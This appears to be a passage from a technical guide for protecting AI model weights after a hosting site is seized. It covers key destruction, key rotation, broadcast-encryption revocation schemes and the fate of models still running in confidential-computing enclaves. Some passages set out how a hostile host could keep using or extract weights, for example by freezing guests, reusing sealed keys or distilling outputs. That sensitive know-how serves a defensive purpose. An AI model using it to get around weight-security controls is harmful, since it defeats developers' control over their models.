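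The rule does not affect the 600 serving machines, and the host has good reason not to restart them for a BIOS update. Any flaw that Intel, AMD or NVIDIA later discloses in that firmware will remain unpatched on machines that hold decrypted weights. If one of these flaws lets the host read a guest's memory, the host can extract the weights from a running copy.

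## Destroying the keys to stored weights

The host at the example site can keep the encrypted checkpoints on its disks for years and wait for someone at the developer's key broker to make a mistake. The developer can remove this risk by destroying the keys, which makes the stored weights unreadable on every disk, backup and snapshot, including copies the developer doesn't know about. But destroying the keys can't be undone, and it fails if even one usable copy of the key survives.

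### Deleting data by deleting its key

Engineers call this method crypto-shredding or cryptographic erase. Boneh and Lipton were the first to propose it, according to *Accelerating Secure and Verifiable Data Deletion in Cloud Storage* (2023). The owner encrypts a file before saving it to disk, and later deletes the file by discarding the key. If a cloud provider encrypts the file, the customer has to trust the provider to delete the key. A developer can avoid relying on the provider by encrypting its weights before sending them to the site.

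Destroying the key leaves the encrypted weights on the disks, and they are only as safe as the encryption. An attacker who tried a trillion trillion keys a second would need about 11 million years to try every possible 128-bit key, so guessing is infeasible. To recover the weights, the host would have to find a surviving copy of the key or a flaw in the cipher.

### The conditions in the NIST guideline

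The current US guideline on erasing data is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88 Revision 2), which Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) wrote for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the July 2025 public draft, they explain that cryptographic erase may be the only workable option for cloud storage, because the data's owner can't access the physical drives, and they list the conditions for relying on it.

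NIST announced the final version in September 2025. It allows more types of key for cryptographic erase and clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device are acceptable. According to a summary by BitRaser, it also calls for encryption of at least 128-bit strength and a detailed record of each erasure.

| Condition | Can the developer meet it at the seized site? |
|---|---|
| The owner encrypted all the data before storing it | Yes for the files it sent, but a guest may have left readable temporary files behind |
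| The owner knows where the keys are and can erase them there | Yes for a wrapping key in the developer's own key service, no for keys held at the site |
| The owner erases every copy of the keys | Perhaps for the two older checkpoints, but not for the newest if any of the 600 serving machines has kept its key |
| The owner can erase any wrapping keys that protect the data keys | Yes, because the wrapping key is off-site |
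| The owner can identify and use the command that erases the key | Yes, after the key service's waiting period |
| The owner knows how and where any backup or escrowed keys are held | Only if the developer has kept track of its own backups |
| The encryption has at least 128-bit strength | Yes, with a standard cipher such as AES-256 |

The developer can meet most of these conditions without the host's help. The exception is erasing every copy of the keys, because some copies may be in machines the host controls.

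Guidance for this situation is incomplete. *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, January 2026) listed a recommended practice for cloud and virtual storage as still under development, and included what counts as proof of sanitization among the open questions.

### Which key to destroy

Suppose a single wrapping key protects three data keys, one for each checkpoint. The host's disks hold the encrypted weights alongside the three wrapped (encrypted) data keys.

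If the developer destroys the wrapping key, nobody can unwrap the three data keys again, however many wrapped copies the host has made. Each checkpoint is then unreadable unless someone has already unwrapped its data key and kept it.

Destroying only the second checkpoint's data key is harder because the host still has a wrapped copy after the developer deletes its own copies. Anyone who can get the key service to use the wrapping key can recover the data key from that copy, so the developer has to destroy the wrapping key to make the loss permanent.

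The developer can make checkpoints separately destructible by giving each data key its own wrapping key, or by keeping the wrapped data keys at the broker and never storing them at the site. With the second arrangement, the developer only has to delete a checkpoint's wrapped key from the broker and the broker's backups.

Chandramouli and Hibbard accept destroying either the data key or the key that wraps it as cryptographic erase. If the owner destroys the wrapping key, they advise checking that the wrapping is strong enough for the purpose. The host can keep the wrapped data key as long as it keeps the weights, so it might break a weak wrapping years later and recover the key, even if the weights are encrypted with a strong cipher.

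### What one surviving data key can do

A data key is typically 32 bytes long and decrypts every copy of the ciphertext made with it. If the host has 1,000 copies of a checkpoint encrypted with the same data key, obtaining that key lets it read them all. Destroying the wrapping key after that does not stop the host, because it no longer needs to unwrap the data key.

A data key can keep working after its wrapping key becomes unusable, as happens with ordinary encrypted disks in Amazon's cloud. When a customer attaches a disk to a server, the key service unwraps the disk's data key and sends it to a card in that server. The card keeps the plaintext key in volatile memory while the disk is attached, according to AWS's *Putting the pieces together*. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* says that making the wrapping key unusable at this point has no immediate effect on the server or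 the disk. The server needs the wrapping key again only when someone next attaches the disk.

A model server can read the encrypted weights once, decrypt them into protected memory and erase the data key. It then still has the weights in memory, but not the key to the stored files. If the server keeps the weights on an encrypted disk that it reads continually, the key has to stay in memory as long as the disk is in use.

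Erasing the data key after loading matters because the key is much easier to steal than the weights. Suppose a flaw in the TEE leaks 100 bytes a second and the checkpoint is 2 terabytes. The host would need more than 600 years to extract the weights, but less than a second to extract the data key, which it could then use to decrypt the files on its own disks.

Usable keys can also survive in caches and backups. Destroying the wrapping key doesn't affect a key cached locally or a usable data key in an old backup of the broker. A developer that stores data keys in Trustee itself should therefore check old backups as well as the live system. A backup at the developer's premises is less exposed than a cache at the seized site, but an intruder could still steal it, or a court could order the developer to hand it over.

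A key that survives inside a working TEE doesn't immediately give the host the weights, but the developer has to treat the checkpoint as recoverable until every such key is destroyed. If 600 machines serve the model, the host needs to break into only one that still has its key.

### Three ways to divide the keys

When the developer encrypts the files, long before any seizure, it decides how much it can later destroy. A presentation on sanitizing drives from SNIA, a storage industry group, makes the general point that if one person's file has its own key, the owner can purge that file alone by destroying the key, even when copies are spread over several devices.

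Suppose the friendly site stores the same three checkpoints and also serves the newest, and each data key has its own wrapping key. The developer wants to destroy every key that opens a file at the seized site. The table shows how many stored checkpoints each site loses.

| Layout | Data keys in total | Keys to destroy | Lost at the seized site | Lost at the friendly site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One data key for all sites and checkpoints | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
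| One data key per checkpoint, shared by both sites | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One data key per site and checkpoint | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

These numbers assume that no usable data key survives. If one serving machine at the seized site still has its key, the results there change:

| Layout | Still recoverable at the seized site | Permanently lost there |
|---|---|---|
| One data key for all sites and checkpoints | 3 | 0 |
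| One data key per checkpoint, shared by both sites | 1 | 2 |
| One data key per site and checkpoint | 1 | 2 |

Using one data key for everything is the worst layout for a developer that expects to need to destroy keys. The key held by a machine serving the newest checkpoint also decrypts the two older ones, so destroying the key achieves nothing at the seized site until that machine's copy is gone. Meanwhile, the friendly site can no longer load any of its stored files after a restart.

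If each checkpoint has its own data key, as in the example site's original setup, the developer can destroy the keys to the two older checkpoints and keep the key to the newest. Both sites lose the two older checkpoints, but the friendly site can still restart its servers with the model its customers use. Protecting the newest checkpoint at the seized site then depends on the broker continuing to refuse to release its key.

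If the developer destroys the newest checkpoint's shared key, running machines at the friendly site may still hold the data key, and a copy stolen from one of them would open the files at the seized site. The developer can ask the friendly host to help erase those copies, but will want proof that they were erased.

If each site has its own data key for each checkpoint, the developer can destroy the seized site's keys and make everything stored there unreadable without affecting the friendly site's files. The friendly site's keys can't decrypt the seized site's files. The developer has to encrypt each checkpoint twice and can't offer both sites the same download, but these are minor drawbacks. The broker's other defenses are still necessary because the host could try to steal the friendly site's files and obtain a key for them.

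If each site has its own wrapping key but all sites store the same ciphertext, the developer can disable access at one site but can't destroy the stored weights at that site alone. The friendly site's wrapping key still protects the same data keys, so anyone who gets the broker to unwrap a data key there can decrypt the ciphertext at the seized site. To separate the sites permanently, the developer has to use different data keys for each, and therefore different encrypted files.

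There is also a technical limit on how much data one key should encrypt. Most self-encrypting drives and much disk-encryption software use XTS-AES encryption. According to Chandramouli and colleagues, the 2025 version of the XTS-AES standard recommends at most 1 tebibyte (about 1.1 terabytes) per key and sets a hard limit of 256 tebibytes. A 2-terabyte checkpoint would need two keys to follow the recommendation, but the developer could still treat them as a unit by encrypting both with the same wrapping key.

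### How quickly a key service will delete a key

Cloud providers deliberately make permanent key deletion slow, because a customer who deletes the wrong key can lose everything it protects. The rules below apply to a wrapping key in Amazon's and Google's key services. The figures for Google come from Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* and *Key version states*.

| Type of key | Wait before permanent deletion | Ways back |
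|---|---|---|
| AWS, ordinary key | 7 to 30 days, 30 by default, and up to 24 hours more | Cancel the deletion during the wait |
| AWS, primary key with replicas in other regions | The replicas' wait, then the primary key's own wait of at least 7 days | Cancel during the wait |
| Google Cloud, ordinary key | 24 hours to 120 days, 30 days by default | Restore the key version during the wait |
| Google Cloud, import-only key | 0 to 120 days, 30 days by default | Restore it during the wait, or import the original key again at any time |

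At Google, a developer can set the waiting period before a key is destroyed only when creating the key. A developer that accepted the 30-day default can't shorten it after a seizure, so one that wants to be able to destroy a key within a day has to choose 24 hours at the start. At Amazon, the developer can choose a seven-day wait when it schedules the deletion.

Replicas can extend the wait indefinitely, because AWS won't delete a primary key until its last replica is gone. The replicas and then the primary must each wait at least seven days, so the whole process takes at least two weeks. The developer should disable every replica at the start, because a usable replica in another region can unwrap the same data keys.

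Google calls the waiting state "soft deleted", meaning the key can't be used but can still be recovered. Some services let an authorized administrator purge a soft-deleted key early. Microsoft's Azure Key Vault has an optional setting, purge protection, that prevents this until the retention period ends. This guards against sabotage by an insider, but it also stops the developer from permanently destroying the key early in an emergency.

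A developer that imports a key may still have the original elsewhere. It can remove an import-only key from Google's service immediately if the waiting period is set to zero, but the key's destruction is complete only when the developer has also destroyed the original. At AWS, removing imported key material is reversible, but deleting the whole symmetric key entry is not. AWS binds each ciphertext to the entry that produced it, so the service can't decrypt old data even if the developer imports the same material into a new entry.

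A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. Developers can connect their own HSMs to a cloud key service, and the rules then depend on the arrangement:

- **Amazon's CloudHSM clusters.** After the usual wait, AWS tries to delete the key from the cluster but may leave it there if the cluster is disconnected. It doesn't delete the key from cluster backups. The developer has to find out when the key was created and delete every backup that might contain it.
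- **An external key store.** Deleting the entry at AWS has no effect on the external key itself. The developer has to erase the key on its own device, under that device's rules, and then deal with the device's backups.

Even then, the developer has to trust the device's report that it deleted the key. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) criticizes deletion inside such modules because the user must trust software they can't inspect. The proposed alternative is a provable deletion scheme, which would let the user verify the operation. A developer worried about a hostile host therefore has a reason to keep the wrapping key in a module that the host has never handled.

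### Covering the wait

The developer can disable the wrapping key at once, as it would when withdrawing permission, and then schedule its deletion, so that the key can't be used during the waiting period. At AWS, scheduling the deletion also makes the key unusable, after a short delay while the change spreads.

The remaining risk is that somebody, such as a host with a captured administrator, tries to cancel the deletion before the deadline and enable the key again. The developer should therefore require the same four approvals for cancelling as for reopening the site. AWS logs the scheduling and the final deletion, and can raise an alarm if anyone tries to use the key in between. An attempt from the seized site would mean that the host is still trying to get access, while one from the friendly site might mean that it depends on the same key.

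Starting a deletion, unlike disabling a key, should also require several people, because a single malicious employee could otherwise destroy the keys for every site. The waiting period offers some protection, but only if somebody notices the scheduled deletion in time.

### What destruction adds to a refusal

After a developer withdraws permission, the key still exists, so the broker has to refuse every request for as long as the host keeps the ciphertext. Over several years, an engineer could restore an old policy by mistake, or an intruder could take over the broker and approve the host's requests. A court or government could order the developer to reopen the site, or the host could coerce four of the five people who approve such changes.

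Once the developer has destroyed every copy of the key, none of these events can release it. Even if the broker has incorrect information about the site, the chips or the firmware, or accepts forged attestation evidence, it has no key to hand over for those files.

Destroying the keys therefore protects best against a long seizure, in which the host has time to pressure the developer's staff and try to break into its systems. It adds little in the first few hours, because disabling the key and having the broker refuse requests already stop new requests. It never stops the 600 machines serving the model.

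### The cost of a false alarm

If the developer destroys the keys and then learns that the site was never seized, it can't make the old files readable again. To restore the site's access, it has to encrypt another copy of the weights under a new key and send it there. For three checkpoints of 2 terabytes each, the transfer would take about 80 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection at full speed.

Destroying the key is safe only if the developer has another copy of the weights that can be decrypted without it. A master copy on the developer's own machines will also become unreadable if its data key is encrypted with the same wrapping key. Before the deadline, the developer should decrypt the master copy with a different key and check that the result's hash matches a known hash of the weights.

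The developer should also find out what else the wrapping key protects. AWS doesn't keep a list of the data encrypted under a key, so the developer needs its own inventory and can check past use in the logs. The site may hold data that exists nowhere else, such as a customer's fine-tuned version of the model on a guest's encrypted storage. If the key to that storage depends on the same wrapping key, the customer permanently loses its work when the developer destroys the wrapping key.

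The developer could disable an ordinary AWS key at hour one and, as soon as it confirms the seizure, schedule the key's deletion with a seven-day wait. If the host's lawful managers regain the building on day three, four people can cancel the deletion and re-enable the key, and the servers can load the files already on their disks. If the managers regain it on day nine, the key has been deleted and the developer has to send all three checkpoints again.

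## Encrypting later checkpoints under new keys

The developer can also keep a seized site from getting newer models. It encrypts each later checkpoint under a key the site cannot obtain, and gives that key only to the sites it still trusts. The developer can do this alone, starting with its next release, but the host keeps the checkpoints it already has.

Engineers call encrypting later checkpoints under new keys "key rotation", but they also use that term for three other operations. A developer that orders the wrong one will get no additional protection.

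### Four operations called key rotation

| Operation | What changes | Use after a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting a new checkpoint under a new data key | The new checkpoint only | Keeps the new checkpoint from the host |
| Rewrapping an old data key under a new wrapping key | The small encrypted key stored with the weights | Little, unless the developer then destroys the old wrapping key |
| Re-encrypting stored weights under a new data key | The files the developer rewrites | Lets the friendly site keep its files when the developer destroys the old key |
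| Renewing the session key between a CPU and its GPUs | The encryption of data moving inside one server | None for stored weights |

None of these affects ciphertext that the host has already copied, which stays encrypted under the old key.

Cloud providers usually use "key rotation" to mean rewrapping, or a change that prepares for it. Rotating a wrapping key leaves old data keys decryptable because, according to AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys*, the service keeps every earlier version until the customer deletes the whole key. AWS therefore sees no security benefit in rotation and recommends it only to customers whose rules require it. A developer that wants to retire the old wrapping key should create a separate new one, so that it can disable the old key without disabling the new one.

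To re-encrypt a stored file, the developer has to read the file and write it again, which it can't do to the host's copies. But it can re-encrypt the friendly site's files under a new data key before destroying the old key that both sites shared, so the friendly site keeps access to all its files.

NVIDIA's August release notes (2025) use "key rotation" to mean renewing the session key, which encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPU. A host that taps this connection can record the encrypted traffic, and its chance of breaking the encryption grows with the amount of data under one key. The H100 also gives each transfer a 96-bit number, and transfers fail when these run out. That release didn't support renewing the key on Blackwell GPUs or in the mode that assigns eight Hopper GPUs to one guest, where the operator had to shut down the guest and start another. At the seized site, the new guest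 would need a key from the broker, but a developer can't count on this to stop a running copy because NVIDIA doesn't estimate how long the numbers last.

### What the new key must not depend on

A new checkpoint is safe from the host only if its data key cannot be derived from any key the seized site holds, and the developer never sends that data key encrypted under one of them. The developer should include every key the site has ever held, since the host may have extracted one from a TEE without anyone noticing.

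A developer could avoid distributing new keys by computing each checkpoint's key as a hash of the previous key, but this would break this rule, because a host with one key could compute all the later ones. Encrypting a site's new wrapping key under its old one also fails, because a host with the old key could decrypt the new one.

Every replica of an AWS multi-Region key can unwrap the same data keys. A developer who gives each site a replica in the nearest region might mistakenly believe that the sites have separate keys.

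Deriving keys is also risky when one adversary seizes two sites. *Key Management for Multicast* (Wallner, 1999) describes a scheme in which each member of a group holds a secret number for every member except itself. When the group's controller announces that member 20 is removed, the others compute a new group key from the old key and member 20's number. Member 20 can't compute the new key alone because it lacks that number. If the controller later removes member 21 as well, the two can pool their numbers and compute every new key.

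### Leaving one site out

Suppose the developer finishes a fourth checkpoint a week after the seizure. It can release it to the friendly site as follows:

1. It generates a random data key and encrypts the checkpoint from the plaintext on its own machines. It discards any version it had already encrypted under a key the seized site could obtain.
2. It wraps the data key under the friendly site's wrapping key and makes no wrapped copy for `site-1`.
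3. It registers the new file and key with the broker, under a policy that accepts only the friendly site's enrolled chips. NVIDIA's *Lifecycle and Change Control* calls for new metadata and an updated key policy whenever a model file or its key changes.
4. It sends the ciphertext to the friendly site, which restarts its servers with the new model.

The developer can readmit the seized site later by wrapping the data key for it under a fresh wrapping key.

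Because the broker approves or denies each request separately, leaving a site out takes no extra work. Leaving one out is harder when sites hold their own long-lived keys, either because each runs a key system inside a TEE or because some have no connection to the developer. The developer then has to send each new data key in a form that only the remaining sites can open.

The simplest solution is for the developer to share a separate key with each site. To exclude one of *n* sites, the developer wraps the new data key *n* − 1 times, once under each remaining site's key. With 1,024 sites, that makes 1,023 wrapped keys. Wallner calls this approach "brute force" and recommends a key tree instead.

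### The cost of removing one site from a key tree

In a binary key tree, each site is at the end of a branch, and there is a shared key at every point where the tree divides. Each site holds its own key and every shared key on its path to the top. All the sites hold the top key, so the developer can send them all a data key by wrapping it once under the top key.

With *n* = 2^*d* sites, an excluded site knows *d* shared keys, and the developer has to replace them all, starting with the lowest. The excluded site shares that key with one neighbor, so the developer wraps its replacement once, for that neighbor. Each of the *d* − 1 keys above has two branches below it, so the developer wraps each replacement twice, once under the new key it has just made for the excluded site's branch and once under the unchanged key of the other branch.

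```
lowest shared key:        1
d - 1 keys above it:      2(d - 1)
total:                    1 + 2(d - 1) = 2d - 1 = 2 log2(n) - 1

for n = 1,024:            d = 10, total = 19
```

The developer sends 19 wrapped keys instead of 1,023, but each site stores 11 keys instead of one. The new top key can encrypt the next checkpoint or wrap its data key. Wallner also shows how to bundle the replacements into *d* larger messages, which for 1,024 sites means 10 messages containing 55 keys.

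The order of replacement matters. If the developer replaced the top key first and wrapped the new one under the old keys below, the excluded site could decrypt it with a key it already held.

### Removing several sites

A key tree works only if the remaining sites receive every update. A site that was offline during a removal can't open the next release until it catches up. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) solved this problem for devices such as DVD players, whose keys never change. The paper belongs to broadcast encryption, a field it credits Fiat and Naor with naming and first studying formally.

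Each release carries a header containing several wrapped copies of the data key. The developer chooses groups that together include every remaining site and no excluded one, then makes one copy for each group. The two methods in the paper form the groups differently.

In the complete subtree method, each group is all the sites in one branch of the tree. To exclude one of 1,024 sites, the developer wraps the data key for the half of the tree without that site, then for the other quarter in the site's own half, and so on down to the site's single neighbor, for a total of 10 wrapped keys. Excluding *r* of *N* sites takes at most *r* log2(*N*/*r*) wrapped keys.

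With the subset difference method, each group contains all the sites in a branch except those in a smaller branch inside it. All sites but one form such a group, so excluding one site takes a single wrapped key. Excluding *r* sites takes at most 2*r* − 1 wrapped keys, and averaged about 1.25*r* in the paper's simulations.

Each site now belongs to far too many groups to store a key for each, so it computes them. For every branch, the developer picks a random label. A pseudorandom generator turns that label into one key and two new labels, one for each of the two smaller branches. Repeating this with the new labels produces a key for every possible exclusion within the branch. A site receives only the labels just off its own path through the tree, and from these it can compute the key for any exclusion that doesn't include itself. Deriving keys this way is safe because the excluded site never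 had the labels it would need.

| Method, for 1,024 sites | Keys or labels each site stores | Wrapped keys to exclude 1 site | Wrapped keys to exclude 16 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys | 1 | 1,023 | 1,008 |
| Key tree | 11 | 19 | At most 304, removing one at a time |
| Complete subtree | 11 | 10 | At most 96 |
| Subset difference | 56 | 1 | At most 31 |

If the developer expects to lose several sites together, such as all those in one country, it can put them in the same branch. Excluding the whole branch then takes no more work than excluding one site.

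An excluded host can still record new releases, and if it later obtains the keys of a newly added site, those keys may decrypt everything it recorded. Naor and colleagues suggest treating every identity the developer has not yet assigned as excluded, which adds at most log2 *N* exclusions to each release.

For AI weights, though, the space saved hardly matters. A wrapped 32-byte key takes up about 40 bytes with the standard method, so 1,023 of them add about 41 kilobytes to a checkpoint of perhaps 2 terabytes. Space was much tighter on DVD Audio discs, which reserved 3 megabytes for the header. Naor and colleagues calculated that subset difference could exclude 250,000 devices in that space, compared with about 10,000 for the method then in use. A developer with a few dozen or even a few thousand sites should use separate keys, because they are simpler and no two sites share a key.

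### Updates that build on an older checkpoint

Developers sometimes send a delta (the difference between the new weights and the old ones) or an adapter (a small set of extra weights trained to work with an existing model) instead of a complete new model.

One common type of adapter leaves a large matrix of weights *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so the model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 10,000 by 10,000, it contains 100 million numbers. If *B* is 10,000 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 10,000, the adapter contains 320,000 numbers, or 0.32% as many. At that ratio, an adapter for a 2-terabyte checkpoint would be 6.4 gigabytes.

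An adapter or delta needs its own new data key, even though it is useless without the older checkpoint. The seized site already has that checkpoint, and one of its 600 serving machines may still have the checkpoint's key, so whoever controls the site could decrypt and use an update encrypted under the same key.

Small updates are also easier to steal. If the host has an extracted copy of the older checkpoint, it could collect the adapter in about two years through a flaw that leaks 100 bytes a second at the friendly site. A complete checkpoint would take more than 600 years. A stolen adapter is less useful to a host that has only running copies, because the serving program can refuse to load any update without the developer's signature.

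These updates also require the friendly site to load the older checkpoint each time it restarts, so the developer can't destroy that checkpoint's shared key without breaking the newer model too. After a seizure, the developer should therefore send the friendly site a complete checkpoint encrypted under a new key.

### How fast the old model falls behind

The value of withholding later checkpoints depends on how quickly AI improves. Nobody has measured that value for a seized site, but comparisons between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, give a rough idea.

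*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models from different years on a single index. On December 3, the best publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Closed models had first reached 337 93 days before that date, and the best score 177 days before it was 323, from Claude Fable 5. A host stuck with the best public model from June would therefore be up to 45 points behind by December.

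A single release can make a large difference. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on a separate index from the research organization Epoch AI (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in a November issue of the same newsletter). Epoch AI compared models released since January 2026 and found that the gap between the best open-weight and closed models also averaged eight points, which it equated to four months of progress.

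The host can also download open-weight models, so a seized model gives it an advantage only until open-weight models catch up. Raschka found that several leading open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind at release. The best one in December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind at its release and 93 days behind a month later. A host that seized the best public model could expect to download something about as good within half a year. If later checkpoints were encrypted under the same keys, the host would keep receiving the developer's latest work.

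The advantage may last longer for hacking. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated the gap in July at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates come from different tests, so they don't show whether the gap grew between July and October.

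All these figures are proxies based on average scores across sets of tests. A seized model could remain unmatched for years at the one task its new owner cares about. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the developer had placed an unreleased model at the site, open-weight models would probably take longer to match it. A host with an extracted copy could also train it further.

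Falling behind the frontier doesn't make a model less dangerous in absolute terms. If it can help someone break into a system on the day of the seizure, it can do the same five years later unless somebody fixes that system. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind the frontier when *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reported that the model had built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. It used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

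AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. Withholding later checkpoints gives defenders a similar advantage over the host, because they can use the newer models to find and fix flaws the old checkpoint could exploit. This works for software that its owners keep up to date, but it helps much less if the old checkpoint can assist with biological weapons, since a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a browser update.

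## What the host can still use after every lever is pulled

Suppose that two weeks after the seizure the developer has used every lever. The broker refuses the site and all its chips, Intel and NVIDIA have revoked the chips' certificates, the seized site's wrapping keys are gone, and new checkpoints go only to the friendly site. The host still has 600 servers running the model. It may also have keys that work without the broker, if the developer allowed them, and readable weights, if the host has broken a TEE.

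### What the host gets from a running copy

If the host can send prompts to the 600 servers, it can have the model write software or search other people's software for flaws. Whether it can send them depends on how the developer set up the service. In the on-site design that NVIDIA describes, the enterprise that owns the data controls which inputs enter and where outputs go. If the host is that enterprise, it had this access before the seizure and keeps it afterwards. If the host only provides the building, requests may arrive encrypted from the developer's own gateway, in which case the host can block them but can't read them or write new ones.

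Some services decrypt requests at a load balancer, a machine that spreads traffic over many servers. If the load balancer is at the site and outside the TEE, the host can read customers' requests and change them before they reach the model. For example, it could replace the developer's standing instructions with its own. A developer can prevent this by decrypting requests only inside the guest and building the standing instructions into the measured program.

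Unless it breaks the TEE, the host can't copy the weights, retrain the model or switch off a safety filter that runs inside the guest. But it can try as many ways around the filter as it likes, because once it cuts the network, the developer can't watch for misuse and close the accounts responsible, as it normally would. The host can also use prompts to look for bugs in the serving program, which will never receive another security fix.

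If each of the 600 servers produced 10,000 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), together they would produce about 518 billion tokens of answers a day. The host could train its own model to imitate those answers, a technique called distillation. The imitation would probably be weaker than the original, but it would belong entirely to the host, and no TEE would protect it. The serving program can make distillation harder by returning only text, without the probabilities the model gave to each possible token.

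The host can't easily turn 600 running copies into more. It can save an ordinary virtual machine to disk and start it again on another server, but a protected virtual machine's memory is useless there without the memory key, which stays inside the original processor. Some processors do support moving protected virtual machines between servers, so the developer should forbid this in the launch settings and have the verifier check those settings.

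### How long the copies last

A running copy ends when its guest or its GPUs lose their memory. The host can postpone most of the events that cause this.

| Event | Effect on the running copy | What the host can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Power loss | Ends it | Use batteries and generators |
| GPU reset | Ends it, because the reset wipes the GPU's memory | Avoid resets, except after a fault |
| Guest crash | Ends it | Little |
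| Serving program crash, with the guest still running | May not end it, if the guest still holds the data key or a decrypted file | Let the program reload the weights |
| Update that needs a restart | Ends it | Skip the update |

After a restart, the new guest has to repeat the whole startup process. In an early-access version of NVIDIA's software for this, a program in the guest carries out attestation with Trustee and, as part of that, moves the GPU into its "Ready" state. At the seized site, the guest would fail attestation and wouldn't receive the data key. The GPUs would still work, and the host could run its own software on them with the protection turned off.

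Hardware faults will therefore reduce the number of copies even if the host is careful. Suppose each server has a fault that ends its copy once every 250 days on average, and that faults happen independently and at a constant rate. The expected number of copies left after *t* days is:

```
copies left = 600 × e^(-t/250)
```

| Time since the seizure | Expected copies left |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 532 |
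| 90 days | 419 |
| 1 year | 139 |
| 2 years | 32 |
| 3 years | 8 |

On these assumptions, the last copy would fail after almost five years on average. The 250 days is only an illustration, because a host without spare parts or vendor support might lose servers faster, and one that ran them gently might lose them more slowly. Even one server running at 10,000 tokens a second produces 864 million tokens a day, enough for a small group of hackers or engineers to use the model all the time.

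The developer can't speed up these failures from outside. That would require cutting the building's power for longer than its batteries and fuel last, which would take a government or an army.

### Client authentication and built-in expiry

The developer can do much more before the seizure, when it writes the serving program. For example, it can add client authentication, so that the program answers only requests signed with an approved key. If the developer's off-site gateway holds the only such key, the developer can stop signing requests at hour zero. The 600 servers then still hold the weights in memory but don't answer any requests.

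Client authentication fails if a signing key is somewhere the host can reach, such as a customer's office in the same building. The developer could revoke that customer's certificate, but the host controls the network and can stop the revocation notice from reaching the guest. Certificates that last an hour are safer, because the guest can reject an expired one without receiving a notice. If the host is the customer, client authentication doesn't help until the host's own certificate expires.

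The other option is built-in expiry, where the program stops unless the broker renews its permission. Suppose each permission lasts 24 hours and working servers renew it every 12. When the developer stops renewing, the host has between 12 and 24 hours of use left. The same margin applies if the broker fails, so the developer has at least 12 hours to repair it before any customer loses access.

The guest can keep time by taking the date from a signed message that the broker sends with the data key, then counting forward from it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can both give a guest a time counter that the host can't adjust. The program has to use that counter because the ordinary system clock may get its time from the host.

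A limit on output does not need a clock. The program could stop after 864 million tokens, a full day's work in the example, and wait for a new approval. Each approval would have to name one guest and include a serial number so that the host could not replay an old one. Without new approvals, the host would get at most about 518 billion tokens from the 600 servers, however slowly it ran them.

| How the developer built the service | Output available to the host after the developer stops cooperating |
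|---|---|
| The host can send prompts, with no expiry | About 130 trillion tokens, if each server lasts 250 days on average |
| The host can send prompts, and permission lasts 24 hours | At most 518 billion tokens |
| The host can send prompts, and the program stops after 864 million tokens | At most 518 billion tokens |
| Only the developer's off-site gateway can send prompts | None |

Expiry reliably stops the model from answering but may not erase the weights. The host decides when the guest's processors run, so it can freeze the guest before the deadline. The program can't erase anything while frozen, and the weights stay in GPU memory as long as the power is on. If the host resumes the guest after the deadline, the program detects that its permission has expired and stops. The host therefore can't use the frozen copy to answer prompts, but it still has the copy and could try to break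 the TEE later.

Outsiders have little way of knowing whether AI companies build such limits into their systems. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for serving language models in TEEs, notes that Google's Private AI Compute is closed-source and that Anthropic's white paper gives only a high-level overview and nothing to deploy. A developer could include the limits in the published, measured program so that customers could check what would happen to their service during a long outage.

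### Keys that stay at the site

A developer that wants servers to restart while the broker is down can seal the data key to one chip and one program, which is fairly safe against ordinary thieves:

```
sealing key = derive(chip secret, program measurement)
sealed file = encrypt(sealing key, data key)
```

The first time the server starts, the guest gets the data key from the broker as usual. It then gets the sealing key from the chip, uses it to encrypt the data key and saves the result to disk. At the next start, the chip measures the program again. If the measurement is unchanged, the guest gets the same sealing key and can decrypt the saved data key.

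On AMD processors, the guest chooses which values are used to derive the sealing key. If the developer's program left out the measurement, the host might be able to run its own program on the same chip, derive the same sealing key and read the data key.

When sealing works properly, the host can't read the data key, but it can restart the approved program as often as it likes. The broker can't prevent this by refusing requests, because the server never contacts it. Vendor revocation has no effect because no verifier checks the certificate, and destroying the wrapping key has no effect because the server doesn't need it. The host only has to keep the sealed file and the encrypted checkpoint, and it can back up both.

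The developer can't safely rely on an instruction to delete the sealed file. Even if the program received the instruction and deleted the file, the host could put an old copy back on the disk. That copy would open normally unless the chip or another trusted device kept a record that the host couldn't roll back.

Sealing also makes the 600 copies last longer. After a crash or a power cut, a server can run the model again in a few minutes instead of losing its copy. If a GPU fails, the host can replace it with one of the 3,200 in the 400 idle servers, unless the program checks the GPUs' identities before it unseals the key. The host permanently loses a copy only if the CPU that sealed the key fails, or if a fault leaves that CPU unable to derive the key.

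A key service inside a TEE at the site is riskier still. The Confidential Computing Consortium, responding to a British government call for information on secure AI infrastructure, mentions generating keys inside a TEE and distributing them to other trusted parties, including other TEEs. If the seized site runs such a service, the 400 idle servers can request keys from it. They are genuine machines with approved software, so the service will probably issue the keys, and the host will then have 1,000 running copies. The developer can't notify the service that the site is now hostile, because the host controls its network connection.

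| Where the key is | What can restart without the broker | Most copies the host can run |
|---|---|---|
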